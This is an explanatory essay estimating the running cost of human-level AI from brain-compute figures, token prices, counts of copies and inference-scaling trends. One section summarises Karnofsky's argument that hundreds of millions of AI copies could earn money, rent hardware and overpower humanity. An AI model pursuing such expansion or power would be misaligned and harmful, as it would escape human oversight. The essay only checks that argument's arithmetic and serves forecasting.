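# Will human-level AI be cheap or expensive to run when first developed?

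## How can the running cost of human-level AI be estimated?

The running cost of human-level AI is the cost of having a trained AI system do work that would otherwise take a skilled person. This cost affects how fast the economy changes once such systems exist. If the first AI able to do an engineer's work costs less per task than an engineer, firms have a reason to use it at once, and millions of AI workers could be running soon after training ends. If it costs ten times as much, firms would use it only for a few unusually valuable jobs until computing becomes cheaper or the software more efficient.

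The running cost of an AI model is the cost of inference, the computation that happens each time someone runs the trained model. Training is the one-time computation that produces the model, and it can take far more computation than a single run. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and needs about 10^10 to label a picture, a billion times less. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second.) A developer pays for training once, however many tasks the model goes on to do, so a model that was very expensive to train may still be cheap to run.

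Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and developers charge by the token. The cost ratio compares this charge with a person's pay by dividing the cost of having the AI do a task by the cost of having a person do it. If the ratio is below 1, the AI is cheaper.

The cost of replacing an hour of human work depends on how fast the system works and how often it succeeds. A system that costs $60 an hour and does in one hour a job that takes a person four costs $15 per hour of human work replaced. If it succeeds half the time, each success costs about twice as much, plus the cost of checking which attempt worked.

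### Human-level at what?

There may be no single day on which AI becomes human-level. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by measuring each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experienced professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

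In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. As Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,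 2026) also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models do much worse on other kinds of work. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success from internal data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the real one at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the real one at Google. The real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, according to Faisal.

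The cost ratio differs for each kind of task, and it does not yet exist for tasks that AI cannot do at any price. Most of the estimates below do not account for this. They give the hourly cost of a single hypothetical system that could do everything a human brain can do.

### The price of a brain's worth of hardware

For a long time there was no AI system worth measuring, so people based their estimates on the human brain. They estimated how much computation a brain performs per second, looked up what a computer of that speed costs per hour, and compared that cost with a wage.

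Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, multiplied several existing guesses at the computing power needed to match the brain by the price of hardware. At 2015 prices, one FLOP/s of capacity cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain, which converts to roughly 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, came to $3 an hour, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s came to $1,000 an hour. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at three levels of biological detail, and their figures came to between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour. Grace pointed out that if Moravec was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have been under way.

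AI Impacts, the research project on the future of AI that Grace wrote for, also published its own ranges. Its *Costs of human-level hardware* estimates that a brain's worth of FLOP/s cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour in 2015, assuming the hardware lasts five years, a range so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The page also gives an estimate based on traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a computer can follow each second. TEPS measures how fast a machine moves information around rather than how fast it does arithmetic. By that measure, a brain's worth of hardware cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. This range is far narrower, but even the low end was too expensive to replace ordinary labor. Adding the two prices together would double-count, because a machine bought for its TEPS also provides FLOP/s. Enough storage for the contents of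 a brain cost less than ten cents an hour, so it hardly affects the total.

*Human-level hardware timeline* (AI Impacts, 2017) defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations as a brain at no greater cost than a human worker, whose pay it takes to be very roughly $100 an hour. If H is the performance per dollar that meets this standard, C is current performance per dollar, and R is the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year, then the wait in years is the logarithm of H/C to the base R. With the ranges AI Impacts thought reasonable, the result ran from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware had already met the standard, a 45% chance that it would do so between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. It said it was not confident in these numbers. They also cover only hardware,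 and human-level AI would still need software that uses the hardware as well as the brain uses neurons.

### From the brain to a running requirement

Those ranges are wide mostly because researchers don't know how much the brain computes. Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt to reduce that uncertainty. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving.

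The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between brain cells, and Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modeling whether each neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. Carlsmith argues that learning plausibly fits within this range too, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals probably add little, since they are mostly slower, less precise or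 rarer.

Three other methods serve as checks:

- The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up. The retina gives anything from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on whose model of the retina one uses.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and a physical law, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. It gives a ceiling.
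- The communication method works from how much information moves around inside the brain. Carlsmith did not vet these estimates.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. One reason for a higher estimate is that scaling up a very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower estimate, such as noise and redundancy among neurons, stronger.

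These estimates concern how much computation is sufficient. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge there but not whether a better design would need half as many.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to run transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, in order to predict when it would arrive. Cotra took a central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed somewhat cruder than what evolution had produced. The result is a wide distribution centered near 10^16 FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed. Cotra estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network,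 which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. Training the model would take so much computation that the same machines could afterwards run a very large number of copies, but the hourly cost of each copy depends only on the computation needed to run it.

### Dollars per hour

Converting FLOP/s into dollars requires a price for computing. If a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour, a system that needs 10^16 FLOP/s occupies 25 chips and costs $62.50 an hour. The last column compares the hourly cost with that of a skilled worker who costs $120 an hour.

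| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Chips | Cost per hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1/40 | $0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 10^15 | 2.5 | $6.25 | 0.05 |
| 10^16 | 25 | $62.50 | 0.5 |
| 10^17 | 250 | $625 | 5 |

An AI that needs about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s costs as much to run as a worker paid between $120 and $150 an hour. That is only twice Cotra's central figure, which is uncertain by several factors of ten in each direction. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the AI is cheaper than nearly every worker, but at the top of Carlsmith's range it costs more than most professionals.

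The rent and chip speed are illustrative assumptions, and newer chips change both, but the costs depend only on the ratio between them. A rent of $5 an hour for the same chip doubles every cost in the table, while a chip three times as fast at twice the rent cuts them by a third. The estimate is more likely to be wrong about how much of the chip's speed is useful. Carlsmith warns that memory, and the speed of moving data in and out of it, often limit AI systems more than arithmetic does. If the chips spend nine tenths of their time waiting for data, the cost rises tenfold.

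The example also suggests that computing has become cheaper more slowly than people hoped in 2015. Grace expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, which would have cut the price of Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOP/s from $1,000 an hour to about $100 by 2019 and below $2 by 2026. In the example, it costs $62.50 an hour. The comparison is rough, since Grace priced hardware that the buyer runs around the clock, while rent includes the provider's costs and profit. Still, it fits the slower recent decline that AI Impacts noted, about tenfold every 10 to 16 years. In that calculation, AI Impacts estimated the brain at 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At the example's prices, the low end costs less than a $100-an-hour worker and the high end costs more than $2,000 an hour, so whether brain-equivalent hardware is now cheaper than that worker still depends on which brain estimate is right.

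### Counting tokens instead

The other method starts from the price of an existing model. In a 2023 online forum exchange, one commenter began with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which cost $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. If a human-level successor cost tens of billions of dollars to train, about 300 times as much as GPT-4, and its running cost rose by the same factor, a thousand tokens would cost $18. The commenter treated a model's output as something like a person's stream of consciousness and assumed it would run at talking speed, 130 words a minute. At that speed, the model would produce 10,400 tokens an hour, costing $187 an hour or nearly $400,000 over a working year. That is more than most professionals earn, but less than some software engineers do.

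Another commenter found a mistake in the second assumption. Developers who use 300 times more computation for training split the increase between a bigger model and more training data, rather than making the model 300 times bigger. The model might be 15 times the size and trained on 20 times the data, and only the size raises the cost of each token. The second commenter put the corrected figure at about $15 an hour, though 15 times GPT-4's price is a little over $9. The first commenter accepted the point. The second commenter added that the first human-level systems might cost more than this to run, because developers can get better results from a given model by using more computation on each task, a practice known as inference scaling. If they reach human level early by doing a lot of it, running costs could be higher by several factors of ten.

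The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that an AI uses tokens at the rate a person talks. An AI agent may write pages of reasoning before it acts and reread the same files many times. If it uses a million tokens instead of 10,400 to do an hour of human work, the cost rises from $9 to about $900. Researchers can measure how many tokens agents actually use, and measured costs per task are better evidence than any analogy with speech.

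The two routes also give very different estimates. A simple neural network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model writing at talking speed needs about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range and costs about 4 cents an hour at the example's prices. Cotra's central figure is more than a thousand times higher. It would be far too high if a model of that size could do skilled work at talking speed, but the two estimates would roughly agree if the model needed a thousand times as many tokens to do the same work.

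### Are AI algorithms as efficient as the brain's?

The main objection to the brain-based approach is that an AI's algorithms may use far more or far less computation than the brain does for the same work. Carlsmith's calculation would also have given 10^15 FLOP/s in 1980 with the same neuroscience, although the AI methods of 1980 would have needed vastly more computation than today's to do anything useful. Grace described two extremes. The brain may run on easy ideas, in which case enough hardware and a little tinkering will match it, or it may contain big algorithmic secrets, in which case making up for them by brute force would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware."

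Cotra's factor of ten is a judgment call meant to allow for this, and the evidence behind it is loose. Human-made devices tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, which supports a larger factor. But AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed roughly as sophisticated as a bee, which supports hardly any adjustment. An AI worker can also omit much of what brains evolved to do. Cotra widened the distribution considerably to reflect this uncertainty.

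People sometimes base the objection on energy instead, since a brain runs on very little power. This version is weak as an argument about running costs, because renting a chip costs far more than powering it. An A100, a chip from 2020, can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 250 watts, which costs under 3 cents an hour if electricity is ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Later reviews of Cotra's report have done little to estimate the factor more precisely. One early reviewer adopted the model with a few changes, which included dropping one of its assumptions about training, reweighting others and lowering the forecast of developers' spending. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, re-examined the model's inputs, also to estimate when developers could obtain the computation needed to build transformative AI. Cotra and these reviewers used the running requirement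 as an intermediate step in forecasting that date.

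## How many copies could run once the first one is trained?

Training a model takes an enormous number of chips, which can run copies of the model once training ends. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that the first human-level AI would therefore soon exist in many copies. Karnofsky imagined a system, ready around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their number would keep growing. Karnofsky was arguing that AIs no smarter than people could still overpower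 humanity because there would be so many of them.

### Checking the arithmetic

The count comes from one division:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s to run each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the compute used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year.

The estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s to run one copy is doubtful. Karnofsky described it as about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, but it is a tenth of Cotra's figure for the brain. Cotra's central figure for an AI system was near 10^16 FLOP/s, and at that rate the same training budget runs only about 3 million copies. Karnofsky also wrote that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher count, which could still be true because they include a much larger training run.

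The training figure of 10^30 FLOP was about ten times what Cotra expected a developer to have available in 2036, and it is far larger than any known training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That much computation would run 160,000 copies for a year at 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 1,600 at 10^16. Epoch also finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, a pace that would reach 10^30 FLOP roughly five years after Grok 4.

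If training lasted 100 days, the same machines could run 3.65 times as many copies at once as the formula gives. A copy running nonstop would also work 8,760 hours a year, more than four times the 2,000 hours of a full-time job. However, a developer that rented its machines would need as much money again to run the copies. It could probably raise the money once its speculative project had produced a working human-level system, but if it had spent 99% of its budget on training, it would start with about a hundredth of Karnofsky's number.

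Each copy can be expensive to run even when there are millions of them. At the chip prices in the earlier example, 10^30 FLOP costs about $1.7 trillion. For a year of nonstop work, that is $5,500 per copy if 320 million copies run, or about $550,000 per copy if 3 million run. Both counts are in the millions because they assume that someone has spent $1.7 trillion on training and is prepared to spend the same amount again on running copies.

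### The same sum for a language model

For a language model, the calculation doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computation. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because after each forward pass through the network the computer makes a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP to train and about 2N FLOP for each token it later handles. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so the computation used to train a model of any size is enough to run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

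Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, so a budget like theirs buys 45 trillion. How many workers that makes depends on how many tokens it takes to replace an hour of human work:

| Tokens per human hour replaced | Tokens per 2,000-hour year | Worker-years from 45 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 million | 2.25 million |
| 100,000 | 200 million | 225,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 billion | 22,500 |

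If each agent uses a million tokens an hour instead of running at talking speed, the number of copies that could run after training falls from millions to about the number of employees at a large company.

The simple formula doesn't account for chips doing less useful arithmetic per hour when they run a model than when they train one. In its estimates of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in ordinary training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error, because that stage consists largely of running the model. So the same chip-hours might produce half as many tokens as the formula gives. The formula also leaves out the extra computation per token that long inputs require.

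Other omissions make the count too low. Reinforcement learning adds to the training budget without adding to the 15 trillion tokens. Developers also own far more computing power than one training run uses. The discussion of *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of a forecasting model described below, cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, at a time when OpenAI was spending a total of $7 billion a year on computing. If that whole budget went to running copies, about 17 times as many copies could run.

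### Trading training for running

Developers can choose a system's running cost within limits, though the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. They can train a smaller model on more data, which costs more at first but makes every later token cheaper. Or they can spend less on training and have the model generate many answers to each question and pick the best, which raises the running cost.

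Epoch's article on allocating compute uses a survey by Villalobos and Atkinson of techniques that trade training compute against inference compute. As a rule of thumb, each technique cuts one by about a factor of ten and raises the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Some techniques save more. Repeated sampling, for example, can cut training compute by up to a factor of a thousand when answers are easy to check, but it takes up to a million times more inference compute. It cuts training compute by only a factor of 10 when answers are hard to check, and takes about 28 times the inference compute.

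Epoch AI concludes from this that developers should use similar amounts of computation for training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit to train a model and 100 to run it for customers. If using ten times as much for training cuts the computation needed to run the model tenfold, the total falls from 101 units to 10 + 10 = 20, and customers notice no difference. Any large imbalance leaves room for a similar saving. The tradeoff doesn't have to be exactly even for this to hold. If a tenfold increase in training cut inference a hundredfold, the best split would be two thirds for training and one third for inference, which are still of the same order of magnitude. The conclusion fails if developers run out of ways to trade training for inference, or badly misjudge how much people will use the model.

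This makes Karnofsky's second budget, as large as the first, look like ordinary business practice. But it also means that the first human-level system need not be the cheap-to-run one Karnofsky had in mind. A developer that wants to serve hundreds of millions of users has reason to train longer. If it mainly wants to get there before its competitors, it has reason to train less and accept a higher running cost, and then the count falls twice over, since the budget shrinks and each copy uses more of it. With an even exchange, starting from Karnofsky's inputs:

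| Training FLOP | FLOP/s per copy | Copies for a year | Cost per copy-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million | $0.63 |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3.2 million | $6.25 |
| 10^28 | 10^16 | 32,000 | $62.50 |

A hundredfold saving on training thus reduces the number of copies that could run by a factor of 10,000. Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by the research organization Forethought, argues that many ideas in AI governance will need adjusting for this kind of shift.

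The scarcity might not last. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats a model's output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference computation, T is training computation and c is probably around 1. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both gets four times the output, because it runs twice as much inference on a model that produces twice as much per unit of inference. The formula holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, beyond which more training no longer makes up for less inference.

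### Why running costs almost vanish in Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built this trade into a forecast of how fast AI will go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. By default, Davidson assumes that an AI able to do all of them would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and 10^16 FLOP/s to run. With these figures, Karnofsky's formula gives 3 trillion copies running for a year, and Davidson, with some further assumptions, gets about 10 trillion. Running one copy for a 2,000-hour working year takes about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-trillionth of the computation needed to train it. Davidson therefore found that the computation needed to run AIs rarely holds automation back.

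The number of copies is this large almost entirely because of the assumed training requirement. Dividing the training requirement of 10^36 by the running requirement of 10^16 gives 10^20 seconds, enough to run one copy for about three trillion years, or three trillion copies for one year. A training requirement that large is plausible if AI has to learn from a very large number of tasks that each take weeks or months. If learning is easier than that, human-level AI arrives sooner but with fewer copies. *Takeoff speeds update* re-estimated the training requirement from how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate, and arrived at about 2 × 10^32. If the running requirement stays at 10^16, that reduces the count from 3 trillion to about 630 million. Davidson warned that if the training requirement is below 10^28, there may be too few AIs to speed up research much. At 10^28, the formula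 gives 32,000 copies.

With so much spare computation, a developer could start automating work before its training run is big enough, by using more computation to run a weaker model. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In one of Davidson's examples, a developer does a training run 100 times too small, on machines that could run 100 billion copies of the full-strength system. Even if the weaker model needs 100 times the computation to do the same work, the developer gets the output of a billion full-strength copies. Including this tradeoff in Davidson's forecasting model brings full automation about five years sooner.

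Davidson's model compares running costs mainly with training costs, but a firm deciding whether to hire a person compares them with a wage. A hundred times 10^16 FLOP/s costs $6,250 an hour at the chip prices used above, about 50 times a skilled worker's pay. Better chips and algorithms, both of which the model includes, would lower that cost before such a system existed, but being able to run trillions of copies would not. Demand for such a system may also be lower than the trade suggests. If fitting AI into a business is itself costly, firms may want only models that are cheap to run, and a developer that reached human level by spending heavily on each task would have few customers outside research.

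### Counts from a fleet of chips

The best-known forecasts of AI populations start with the chips a company will own, estimate how many tokens those chips can produce, and divide by the number a person "thinks" in the same time. A copy that runs faster than a person can do more work in that time, so the forecasts can be compared only after multiplying the number of copies by their speed.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected fleets of tens of millions of chips by 2027. He assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, and that the cost per token would stay about level as models improved. He concluded that the fleet could do the work of perhaps 100 million researchers, day and night. If an hour of work took a million tokens instead, the same fleet could do the work of about 600,000 researchers.

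*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has fewer copies running at much higher speeds. It has 50,000 agents working at 15 times human speed in September 2026 and 330,000 at 57 times human speed in October 2027. The later figure equals about 19 million people working around the clock, or 82 million in full-time jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave less detail about the "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected that the computers used to train such a model would run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei suggested picturing 50 million geniuses who work ten times as fast as people. Neither essay gives the number of tokens per hour of work.

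Chips are most efficient when they serve many users at once, but each user's output slows as the group grows. A company that wants each copy to think 57 times as fast as a person therefore has to serve smaller groups, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023) for running models, and that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. They converted tokens into workers in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods, they estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval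 from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain would have given only about 100,000.

The measured token counts deserve more weight, but a rougher calculation gives a similar result. Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labor on tasks that models could already do. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips running around the clock would replace about 2.9 million people working eight-hour days.

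The table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in tokens per task on each count, with the hardware unchanged.

| Estimate | Hardware | Tokens per human hour | Human-speed equivalents | With ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Tens of millions of chips, 2027 | 6,000 | 100 million | 10 million |
| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | One leading company's fleet | Set by assumed speed | 19 million | 1.9 million |
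| Amodei, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 500 million | 50 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 30,000 to 1 million | 7 million | 700,000 |

The gap between Epoch's figure and the others is about three times wider than it looks, because Epoch counts workers with eight-hour days and the others count minds that run continuously.

Fleets have grown since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Another year at that pace would have raised the 7 million to about 28 million by October 2026, assuming the same model and tokens per task. Computing power alone may understate the growth in how many copies could run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists data showing that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.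 The measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which are important for running models.

Longer tasks use up much of this growth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, could run on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as in long agent tasks. If an hour of human work takes a million output tokens, the chips could do the work of 72 million people at once in the first case and 1.8 million in the second.

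Heavy users are already near that rate. Epoch AI calculated that Meta's employees used about a million output tokens each per working day, and that Apple allowed some engineers a budget worth about 5 million tokens per working day, or over 600,000 an hour. Those tokens assist people who are still doing their jobs, so replacing the people might take more. Total token use has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size has been growing 3.4-fold.

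If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, OpenAI's 2025 fleet cost about $29 million a day, or 50 cents per hour of work if it supported 7 million AI workers and $9 if it supported 400,000. Even at $9 an hour, AI is far cheaper than a software engineer, but only for work it can already do. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including the two most capable on its index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. If a model that met that standard needed 100 times as many tokens per hour of work, the larger fleet of late 2026 would support about 280,000 such workers, at roughly $50 an hour each.

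## Is a new AI ability expensive when it first appears?

Inference scaling lets a developer reach a new ability early by paying for more computation each time someone uses the model. The model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts and picks the best. When OpenAI gave o1, its first reasoning model, about 100 times as much computation on a competition mathematics exam, the model's score rose from roughly 20% to 80%.

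Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in a February 2025 essay for Forethought that scaling up inference instead of training could make the first human-level systems expensive and few in number. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training. At that rate, matching the benefit of 100 times more training would take about 700 times as much inference on every task.

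Ord would have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labor if the older trends in training had continued. If developers instead reach human level by using 100 times as much inference, a system that would have cost $5 an hour may cost up to $500 an hour, and the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Ord thought there might then be a period when human-level AI existed but cost more than human labor, which would give researchers time to study it and show it to world leaders before it transformed the economy.

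The extra cost would vary by task. Inference scaling helps most when answers are easy to check or when people need a long time to think a problem through. A user can spend 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard proof and nothing extra on an email. Many techniques also reach a point where more computation hardly helps.

### The price of solving a puzzle

The best-known example is OpenAI's o3, which was tested in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles that most people find easy. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, which runs the test, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, using 57 million tokens and costing $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so o3 cost about 5 times as much as a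 person in the cheaper run and about 900 times as much in the more expensive one.

The $4,560 is an estimate. ARC Prize first put the cost at around $3,000, then raised it to possibly $30,000, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported in 2025. ARC Prize based the current figure on the price of o3-pro, a model OpenAI released later. The o3 that OpenAI sold was a different version from the one ARC Prize tested, so every estimate is based on another model's price.

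By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is about a tenth of what a person costs, and almost 9,000 times cheaper than o3's best run. That last comparison exaggerates the progress, because o3's last 12 percentage points had cost so much. Gemini was only 50 times cheaper than o3's six-attempt run, though it also scored far higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 98.5% for the leading models of November 2026, and 87.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters.

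ARC-AGI-1, a famous test, is a poor guide to how fast other AI abilities get cheaper, because developers had a strong reason to do well on it and OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the trend across many more models. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on three of Epoch AI's tests, which cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model may cost less per token than an older model but more per question.

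For each test they fitted this equation:

log(price of running the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

Performance here is the logit of the score, log(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a buyer would have had little reason to choose it.

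| Test | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software repair | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The paper summarizes this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The software result rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall in prices. This uncertainty matters because AI agents do most of their paid work in software. The rate also depends on how good the model is. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

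Some of the decline in price comes from competition between sellers. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers can't charge much above cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut prices roughly threefold each year.

Over the same period, the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs 10 times more. Developers have spent more than they saved on building larger models that reason for longer. The estimate for record holders is uncertain because only five to seven models held the record on each test. It does show that the ratio of AI cost to human cost rose, since the questions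 and the cost of having a person answer them stayed the same. The ratio started very low. Among the models that were good value at release, the median price of running the whole science test was 8 cents.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a new ability stays more expensive than human labor. If the ability starts out costing R times as much as human labor and its price falls by a factor of f each year, the two cost the same after log(R) ÷ log(f) years, assuming wages don't change.

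| Starting cost ratio | Years to parity, price falling 5-fold a year | Years to parity, price falling 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

An ability that at first costs ten times as much as a person would thus take 1 to 1.4 years to cost the same. For o3's best ARC-AGI score, the formula predicts three to four years, but the price fell below a person's in little more than a year. If prices fell only 1.7-fold a year, the rate for the lowest band of scores, an ability that started at ten times human cost would take more than four years.

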